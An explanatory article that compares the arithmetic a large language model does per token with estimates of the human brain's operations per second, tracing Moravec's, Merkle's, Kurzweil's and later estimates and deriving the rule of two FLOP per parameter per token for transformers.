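# How the computing that large language models use compares with estimates for the human brain

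## The comparison and the forecasts behind it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by doing arithmetic on a very large store of numbers. Anyone who knows the model's size can estimate how much arithmetic each piece takes. Attempts to express the human brain's computing as a number of operations per second are much older. From the late 1980s, most estimates by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a few others lay between 10^13 (ten trillion) and 10^16 (ten quadrillion). Moravec and Kurzweil also used such figures to forecast when machines would match people. Now that language models converse fluently, their arithmetic can be compared with the old estimates for the brain.

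### Units and terms

An operation is one elementary step of computing, but writers on the brain mean different things by it. Moravec counted machine instructions, the single commands a processor carries out. Kurzweil wrote of "calculations". In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) thought none of the usual measures of computer speed quite suited the brain and suggested counting synapse operations instead. A synapse is the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. For language models, the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part.

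FLOP counts floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of those operations per second. Moravec's unit, MIPS (millions of instructions per second), is also a rate. His best-known figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is therefore 10^14 instructions per second.

A supermarket till does the same kind of arithmetic on a small scale. When a customer buys twenty different products, the till multiplies the quantity of each by its price and adds the result to a running total. That takes twenty multiplications and twenty additions, or 40 FLOP. If the till finishes in a tenth of a second, it runs at 400 FLOP/s. The prices correspond to a model's parameters, the stored numbers that stay the same from one customer to the next, and the quantities correspond to the input. A language model has billions of parameters rather than twenty, and it works in many stages, using the totals from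 one stage as the quantities for the next.

A large language model takes in and produces text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. Each run through the whole calculation, called a forward pass, produces the next token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation, so a 300-word reply takes about 400 forward passes.

Using a finished model in this way is called inference. Training is the process that sets the parameters. In the supermarket example, it would mean starting with random prices, then repeatedly comparing the totals with the correct ones on many old receipts and adjusting every price slightly. Training takes vastly more FLOP than any single reply. The brain estimates describe the rate at which a working brain runs, so inference is the more natural comparison. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*,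 already made this distinction. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power that would fit in a robot, to do the learning. Copies of the result would then run on much less powerful processors.

### Moravec's forecasts

The hardware-parity approach starts from an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs, or how many would be enough to do what it does. The forecaster then extends the trend in the price of computing to the year when a machine of that speed becomes cheap, and expects human-level AI at about that time. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the calculation more narrowly, as an estimate of when computers will have enough raw power to match a human intellect. That intelligence would follow from raw power is a separate claim, and forecasters differed on how closely it would follow.

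When Moravec began working in AI, the prevailing view was that computer speed hardly mattered. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In the early 1970s, Moravec was working on stereoscopic vision, a basic function that his laboratory's mainframe could not perform in real time. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how he then tried to work out how much computing power the job needed, and how the answer changed over three decades.

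Moravec's first figure, which he wrote up in 1974, was 10^12 operations per second, based on a comparison of switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. AI researchers then had machines of about 10^6 operations per second, so most of them found the estimate absurdly pessimistic. Moravec was still hopeful, because the cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade. He thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of the new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from later in the decade, he still expected the millionfold gap to close within ten years. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo project for AI and was thinking of a supercomputer in about twenty years.

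For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec redid the estimate starting from the retina and got 10^13. In 2004 he recalled that the price trend had put that much power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The book's forecast was slightly more optimistic about price, with that power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In the 1990s he changed how he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, which raised the figure to 10^14. In the 1998 paper, he predicted that cheap machines would have that power in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030.

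His estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. It rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 alone, but his forecast date for a $1,000 machine did not change, because computers were getting cheaper faster than he had assumed. He estimated that their performance had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

Moravec's forecast depends as much on the $1,000 price as on the speed, so it includes a guess about what people would pay for as well as a guess about the brain. He judged that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he did not expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of actual people were available for less. He reasoned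 that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

His evidence that hardware determines the pace of AI progress came mostly from robot vision. A computer of 1 MIPS could track a white line on a mottled background. At 10 MIPS a program could follow complex patches of grey, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs for reading print and recognising speech had also improved as computers became more powerful. He attributed AI's long run of disappointing results to a lack of computing power for each program. Computers got far cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers used the lower prices to get more of them, and the power available to any one program stayed at about 1 MIPS. This record fits the claim that too little computing holds programs back. It is weaker support for the claim that enough computing brings success,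 since every case in it used far less computing than the estimate for the brain.

Moravec (1998) writes in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Robot*, that growth in computing power "paces" the arrival of intelligent machines. He allows for a lag in *Rise of the Robots*, where he predicts that a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities will arrive by 2040, ten years or more after the hardware.

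### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil used larger figures for the brain and, at first, much earlier dates. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a personal "neural computer", with circuits built to imitate nerve cells, to match it by 2012. The date depends on his assumption that the number of computing elements in such machines and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, which multiplies total power by four each time and by about a thousand every seven and a half years. The best neural computer he could name, a Ricoh machine, was then 150 million times too slow to match the brain.

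*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) moved the forecast to about 2020, when a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain's estimated 20 million billion calculations per second. Edge's *The Singularity*, a record of Kurzweil's remarks, gives the same brain estimate and computer price, and puts the match about twenty years after he spoke.

Kurzweil gives the fullest version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He collected several estimates of the computing needed to reproduce the brain's functions, which ranged from 10^14 to 10^15, and adopted 10^16 to be safe. He again expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. His chart for ordinary personal computers doesn't reach 10^16 until 2025, but he assumed that specialised chips, or the idle capacity of other people's computers on the internet, would bring the date forward.

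| Forecast | Brain figure (operations per second) | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked chips, a few billion dollars | within about ten years, given an Apollo-scale effort |
| Moravec, 1988 book | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 paper | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10^16 | personal neural computer | 2012 |
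| Kurzweil, 1999 book | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 book | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | about 2020 |

Kurzweil wrote in 1992 that the organisation of the hardware matters at least as much as its capacity, and that a machine with enough capacity would still have a great deal to learn. In 2005 he expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware. This gave his best-known date, 2029, for a machine that passes the Turing test by conversing in text indistinguishably from a person. He puts the "Singularity" of his titles later, at 2045, when he expects the computing power that industry adds each year to be a billion times that of all human brains. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he acknowledged that the software was the disputed part. He expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because he thought brain scanning and modelling were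 improving exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a critical summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would arrive on time.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045, and calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005. He also uses a lower figure for the brain, 10^14, which is a hundredth of his earlier one.

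### The comparison as a formula

Moravec made a similar comparison using chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. A chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain. Moravec took this as support for his estimate because he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and many other fractions would have seemed just as plausible.

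For a language model, tokens take the place of chess positions:

share of the brain figure = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (brain's operations per second)

Comparing a model with the brain requires the model's speed in tokens per second, because operations per token measure an amount of work, while the brain estimates are rates. For example, a model that needs 10^11 operations per token and runs at ten tokens per second, figures chosen for easy arithmetic, performs 10^12 operations per second. That is 1 percent of Moravec's estimate of 10^14, 10 percent of his earlier estimate of 10^13, and 0.01 percent of Kurzweil's 10^16.

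All three terms leave room for choice. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and some produce a long stretch of working, which may or may not be counted, before the answer that the user sees. The pace could be that of a person talking or reading, or the far higher rate of a data centre serving many users at once. The brain figure can cover the whole brain or only the parts that handle language, since people also use their brains to see and walk. Respectable arguments also exist for figures well outside the usual range. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in a 2015 blog post that Kurzweil's number relied on outdated neuroscience and was too low by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because it ignored the processing inside the branches of a single nerve cell. If the brain figure is ten times lower and the other two terms are each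 ten times higher, the answer is a thousand times larger.

Errors of that size had little effect on the original forecasts. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a brain figure that is ten times too low makes the predicted date wrong by a little over three years. Kurzweil estimated that even a thousandfold error would delay his Singularity by only about eight years. In a ratio, however, a thousandfold error in the brain figure makes the result wrong by the same factor.

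The units do not quite match either. The numerator of the formula is in FLOP, while the brain figures are in instructions, calculations or synapse events, and people usually treat one of each as equal. That is a substantial assumption, particularly for synapse events. Kurzweil estimated that the brain has about 10^16 synapse events per second, and thought that a simulation faithful to the individual nerve cells would need about a thousand calculations for each event, or 10^19 per second. He regarded that as an upper bound, relevant to copying a particular person's mind, and considered 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second enough to reproduce what the brain does.

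## Where the brain estimates of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second come from

Researchers estimate the brain's operations per second indirectly, because no instrument can measure them. Each estimate starts from something smaller, such as the work of the retina or the number of signals that cross synapses, and scales it up to the whole brain. The estimates differ partly because the starting points are uncertain and partly because the researchers were asking different questions.

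### What a figure for the brain can mean

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith looked for an amount of computing that would be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did the work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the aim to working out how many bricks are needed to bridge a river when the only example is an old bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but fewer might do because the old design may be wasteful. If the old bridge is made of steel, the number of bricks "equivalent" to it has no clear meaning until somebody explains what the comparison is for.

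A figure for the brain can be read in the same three ways. It can be a count of the brain's operations, which depends on which events in the brain count as operations. It can be an amount that would be enough for a computer to do the same things, given the right software. Or it can be the least that any computer would need. If a program did everything a person can do on 10^12 FLOP/s, 10^14 would still be enough, but it would not be the minimum.

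The brain is much better evidence of how much computation is enough for its tasks than of the minimum they require. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Nick Bostrom on an influential 2008 roadmap for copying brains in software, makes this point in a blog post. His *Energetics of the brain and AI* treats the efficiency of the brain's computation as only a "proof of existence". It shows that a system at least that efficient is possible, but leaves open whether another system could do the same tasks far more efficiently.

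### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its job fairly well and robot-vision programs did something similar. The human retina has about 100 million nerve cells and sends its results to the brain along the million fibres of the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, and that the retina gets through about ten images per second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection of this kind. The retina's work therefore comes to

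100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

For *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons (nerve cells) and got 10^13 for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead. The brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres are about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10^14. He explained that he changed methods because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Unlike a count, scaling by volume gives larger neurons more weight.

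The choice of scaling factor can change the estimate by more than this tenfold difference. Moravec's 1998 paper puts the number of neurons in the brain at 100 billion, which is only 1,000 times as many as in the retina. Scaling by neurons would therefore give 10^12 operations per second, while his earlier figure of 10^13 needs a ratio of 10,000. Carlsmith also considered scaling by mass, synapses and energy use, and found factors from 10^3 to 10^6. Applied to Moravec's retina estimate, these factors give 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain.

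Merkle made a similar calculation with different inputs. He assumed that each fibre carries the result of a "center surround" computation, which compares the light in the middle of a patch with the light around it. He allowed 100 additions for each comparison and 100 comparisons per second, or 10,000 additions per second for each of the million fibres. This gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure. According to his sources, the brain has between 10^10 and 10^12 nerve cells, or 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, so he estimated 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain.

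Both men's estimates covered only part of what the retina does. Carlsmith points out that it can also anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus has not appeared, and adapt to different lighting. Researchers have since trained neural networks, the broad family of programs that includes language models, to predict the signals that leave the retina. Carlsmith estimates that running such networks for a whole retina would take about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. With the same scaling factors, the whole brain would need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

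He gives these larger numbers little weight. They depend heavily on the size of the image and on how networks built for a few cells would scale to a million, and nobody has shown that the retina's work requires so much arithmetic. Moravec's program needed little computing because it left out some of what the retina does, while the networks may need a lot because of how their designers happened to build them. The retina is also unrepresentative of the brain, because it is more specialised than the rest and less able to change with experience.

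Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes and has roughly 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. If the visual cortex only sorted pictures, scaling up by neuron count would give just 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and the network makes mistakes on altered images that people don't make. An estimate therefore has to multiply the result by a guess at how much the network leaves out. Language models present the same problem, since they also match one human ability and leave out others.

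Moravec meant his 10^14 instructions per second as an amount that would be enough. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that is only 1,000 instructions per second each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that would imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. But a chart in the same paper rates the brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, which is a claim about the minimum. His retina calculation can't support that claim, because it shows only how much computing the vision programs of the time used.

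### Counting signals at synapses

When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down its output fibre, which branches to form synapses with other neurons. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of synapse events per second. Merkle used 10^15 synapses and 10 spikes per second to get 10^16 synapse events per second, the top of his range.

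Both of Merkle's inputs now look high. Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and thinks that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. Merkle's rate of 10 spikes per second would also take too much energy. Sandberg cites work showing that an average above 3.1 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he thinks even that limit is probably generous. At 3 spikes per second, Merkle's estimate falls to 3 × 10^15, even if his number of synapses stays the same.

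The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes an even lower count in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He argues that 10^14 is a much better figure for the number of synapses than 10^15, which he traces to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex have. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. His estimate is 10^13 to 10^14 events per second, at least a hundred times lower than Merkle's.

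### Working back from energy

Merkle's own favoured method avoided counting synapses. The brain uses about 25 watts, and he rounded this down to 10 because a good part of it does no useful computing. He then worked out the cost of moving a nerve impulse. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each stretch of fibre behaves like a small capacitor that discharges and recharges as the impulse passes. With a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, the energy is

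½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

Ten watts is ten joules per second, so the brain can afford at most 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre jumps each second.

To convert jumps into synapse events, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses along a signal's path, which textbooks didn't give. He estimated it from the time a person takes to recognise an image, about a tenth of a second. That leaves time for at most 100 synapses at a thousandth of a second each. The signal probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little beyond. That works out at one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to about one synapse event.

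Merkle regarded 2 × 10^15 as an upper bound that was probably right to within a factor of ten. It appears somewhat high given Sandberg's figures for the brain's energy budget. Spiking accounts for only about 13 percent of the brain's energy use, while keeping cells at their resting voltage takes almost three times as much. Thirteen percent of 25 watts is a little over 3 watts, enough for about 6 × 10^14 jumps a second at the energy per jump that Merkle assumed.

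Merkle estimated 10^12 to 10^14 from the retina, 2 × 10^15 from energy and 10^16 from synapses. He concluded that the brain's "raw computational power" lies between 10^13 and 10^16. The three estimates are in different units. The retina figure counts additions, and Merkle was not surprised that a brain would perform fewer of these than of the simpler synapse events. His range therefore reflects differences in what was counted as well as uncertainty about the brain.

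Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing a bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat, sets a much higher upper limit. Sandberg calculates that a 20-watt brain at body temperature could erase at most about 10^22 bits per second. A FLOP on an ordinary computer erases many bits, so the limit in FLOP/s would be lower. Carlsmith uses limits of this kind to bound the computing a machine would need to match the brain. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

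How close the brain comes to this ceiling depends on what counts as an operation. Sandberg tries counting each spike as one yes-or-no decision, which gives about 10^11 bits per second and implies that the brain uses some eleven orders of magnitude more energy than the physical minimum. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* instead treats every synapse event as a multiplication with a precision of up to 8 bits, which would need about 100,000 charged particles to carry out reliably. It concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limits. Even if that is right, it applies only to the energy used per operation, and a machine running a better method could still need fewer operations.

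### How much arithmetic a synapse event is worth

A count of synapse events becomes an estimate in FLOP/s only after someone decides how much arithmetic each event is worth. In the simplest model of a neuron, a spike's arrival adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving cell, which takes about one FLOP. Real synapses are more complicated, and their effects can depend on timing and on what is happening elsewhere in the same branch of the cell. Carlsmith therefore allows 1 to 100 FLOP per event:

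- low end: 10^13 events per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high end: 10^15 events per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith finds a similar range by starting from whole neurons. The brain has about 10^11 of them, and models of when a neuron fires need between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, is at the top of that range. According to Sandberg, it takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. For 10^11 neurons, the two models need about 10^17 and 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider the more detailed model unnecessary for matching what the brain can do.

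The brain also has to learn, and its cells signal to one another in ways other than spikes. Carlsmith thinks the budget can probably cover both, though he is less sure about learning. Many of the changes involved in learning happen slowly, so a program could update them less often. The other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes. He argues that they would add little to the total, even if they matter to how the brain works.

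Several arguments would push the total above 10^17 FLOP/s. A program that updates all 10^14 synapses 1,000 times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs 10^17 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, and more if its model of each synapse is more complex. Other researchers have trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single neuron, and Carlsmith notes that using one of these networks for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

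There are also arguments for figures below 10^13. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each of them may be unnecessary. The brain also had to grow from an embryo and run on little energy, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing, although he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

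Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have favored low figures. He also assumes that the machine has all the memory and communication it needs, which real computers often lack.

Byrnes argues that even one FLOP per event is a generous estimate. He cites research suggesting that some of what happens in the branches of cortical neurons amounts to simple AND and OR operations, which would take much less computation than one FLOP. His main argument is that simulating neurons is wasteful, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a computer chip. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which can do it directly or by simulating every transistor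 of a pocket calculator. The answer is the same, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more work.

He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 million cycles per second. One programmer tried to copy the console perfectly in software, but the copy struggled to run at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less faithful copies had played the same games on PCs running at 25 million cycles per second, only about eight times the console's speed.

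Byrnes would lower the brain figure by perhaps another factor of 100 for this reason, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a "very conservative upper bound" on the computing needed to run a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people have spent a few years making it more efficient. A single high-end graphics card from 2023 could perform about that many operations per second.

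The calculator argument gives good reason to think that simulating neurons takes more computing than is needed to do what they do. It is less useful for predicting how much computing real machines will need, because it assumes that somebody finds the efficient method. Byrnes ranks as the most likely doubt that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of work, and will make up for it with more computing. When he wrote his post, the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus for the computing needed to match a human was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times his bound.

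His count also assumes that the program can skip every inactive synapse. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply full grids of numbers, zeros included. If a grid had ten entries for every real synapse and the chip processed every entry 100 times per second, 10^14 synapses would again take 10^17 FLOP/s. The figure for the same network can therefore vary a thousandfold with the hardware.

### Emulation and estimates since 2025

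Some estimates are much higher because they describe a more demanding task. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report classes a language model trained on someone's diary as a simulation, since it could imitate the writer's style without reproducing anything that happened in the writer's brain.

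Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a brain range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of the overall activity of groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the hardware requirement very uncertain, because nobody knows whether modelling neurons and their connections would be enough for a faithful copy, or whether it would need details as fine as individual molecules. These estimates are for computing that would be enough to copy a brain, so they are of little use for working out what a program needs in order to talk like a person.

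The newest figures mostly rework older ones. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The result matches 86 billion neurons each firing 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, at 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike. Neurons can't fire faster than that because they need a short pause after each spike, and the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to fire that fast at once. The estimate is therefore closer to the peak capacity of a computer chip than to the work a brain does. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, well inside the usual range.

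*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint about how much machine thinking the world's energy could support, cites a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second and adopts 10^16. Sharma says the range depends on which events are counted. Counting spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and including the processing in each neuron's branches and slower chemical signals raises the total. Sharma uses this count of the brain's operations as a rough yardstick and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind.

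An estimate's meaning can also change when another work cites it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, cites Carlsmith for the claim that the brain "does the equivalent of" 10^15 FLOP/s. It then raises the figure by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and uses the result as the minimum needed to run an AI system on the hardest tasks. This minimum is 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way. Carlsmith had said that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough. He specifically declined to call it the brain's equivalent or the minimum, and he found the arguments for lower figures stronger.

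The table gives the reading that fits each estimate.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What counts as an operation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^13 to 10^16 | synapse events, additions | what the brain does |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | machine instructions | enough, with very efficient programs |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | calculations | enough to reproduce the brain's functions |
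| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^15 to 10^43 | FLOP | enough to copy the brain's workings |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 | FLOP | enough, more likely than not |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10^14 | FLOP | more than enough |
| *GATE*, 2025 | about 3 × 10^16 | FLOP | the minimum for the hardest tasks |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 | FLOP | the most a brain could do |
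| Sharma, 2026 | 10^16 | synapse events, treated as FLOP | what the brain does |

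## Operations per token, from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

For short texts, a language model performs about two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses, an estimate accurate to within a few percent. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, uses all 175 billion of its parameters on every token, so each token takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP.

### Two FLOP per parameter

GPT-3 and nearly all later language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token as a long list of numbers. In GPT-3 the list has 12,288 numbers, a length called the model's width. The list passes through 96 layers, each of which changes it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step then works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next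 one.

Most of the work in both steps is multiplying the list by grids of parameters. Each number in the new list is a running total like the one on the supermarket till, with the old list as the quantities and one column of the grid as the prices. As Finn explains in *Inference Arithmetic*, every parameter in the grid takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, uses the same count.

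The number of parameters follows from the model's dimensions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the calculation for the usual design. Attention has four grids, each with as many rows and columns as the model's width. The feed-forward step has one grid that stretches the list to four times its length and another that shrinks it back, and these two together hold as many parameters as eight of the attention grids. Each layer therefore has 12 × width² parameters. For GPT-3 this gives

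12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 1.74 × 10^11, or 174 billion.

The model also stores 12,288 numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and these make up nearly all the rest of the 175 billion total.

The rule of two FLOP per parameter ignores some minor operations, such as rescaling the list of numbers that the model passes from one step to the next. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an analysis of text-generation speeds, leaves them out because their number grows in proportion to the length of that list, while the number of operations needed to multiply the list by the model's grids of parameters grows with the square of its length.

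The rule is less accurate for small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a fuller formula, with separate terms for attention and for scoring the vocabulary. The smallest model that Brown and colleagues trained alongside GPT-3 has 12 layers and a width of 768, so its layers hold 85 million parameters and take 1.7 × 10^8 FLOP per token. Scoring the vocabulary adds 0.8 × 10^8 and attention up to 0.4 × 10^8, which together raise the total by about two thirds. In the full-size GPT-3, scoring the vocabulary adds less than half a percent.

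It is also a rule about transformers, not neural networks in general. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) compared parameters with FLOP across many image-recognition models. The correlation was 0.994 for transformers but only 0.772 for convolutional networks, an older design that reuses the same parameters across a picture.

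### What attention adds

Attention also involves arithmetic that uses no parameters. For each new token, the program compares one list of numbers with a stored list for every earlier token, and the results determine how much weight each earlier token gets. It then adds up a second set of stored lists in those proportions. Both tasks take longer as the text grows. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts two FLOP for every number in each task. The extra cost per token is therefore

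4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens.

GPT-3 could handle at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words. For the last token of a text that long, attention adds 9.7 × 10^9 FLOP, or 2.8 percent. Kaplan and colleagues use a factor of 2 instead of 4, which gives 1.4 percent. That happens to equal the average over the whole text, because on average half of the text comes before a given token.

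Even these small percentages are probably too high for GPT-3, because in alternate layers each token drew only on nearby tokens. This made little difference to the total. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes the saving as negligible in models with more than 100 billion parameters, where the feed-forward steps make up most of the computing. Brown and colleagues left attention out of their calculation because it typically accounted for less than 10 percent of the computing.

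That simplification fails for long texts. The table applies the formula with the factor of 4 to a hypothetical model with GPT-3's layer count and width but not its 2,048-token limit.

| Earlier tokens | FLOP for attention | Total FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 3.6 × 10^11 |
| 8,192 | 3.9 × 10^10 | 3.9 × 10^11 |
| 32,768 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 5.0 × 10^11 |
| 131,072 | 6.2 × 10^11 | 9.7 × 10^11 |

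With the factor of 4, attention would take as much arithmetic as all the parameters together at about 74,000 tokens, and more at 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. With the factor of 2, it would add 3.1 × 10^11 operations at 131,072 tokens, nearly as many as the parameters. How To Scale Your Model puts the point where the two are equal at eight times the model's width for newer designs, which have three feed-forward grids instead of two. That is about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000.

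Developers have also found forms of attention that need less computing, so the amount a long text requires depends on the model's design. For an ordinary conversation of a few thousand tokens, two FLOP per parameter is accurate enough, especially since brain estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

### Where other figures come from

The usual estimate for training is six FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, which is all a finished model needs. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how a change in each parameter would affect the error, which takes about four more. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers it has produced, takes more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight FLOP per parameter for each token in those answers, two to generate it and six to learn from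 it. The count rises to ten if a second copy of the model also evaluates the token.

Some sources also give a figure of four FLOP per parameter for running a model. This may come from a misreading of Kaplan and colleagues, who write that a forward pass takes about 2N "add-multiply operations", where N is the number of parameters. Their 2 already counts the addition and the multiplication separately, but the phrase can be read as 2N pairs, which would be 4N operations. The formula has confused some readers. One asks how to derive it in *Understanding FLOPs-per-token estimates from OpenAI's scaling laws*, a question on an online forum.

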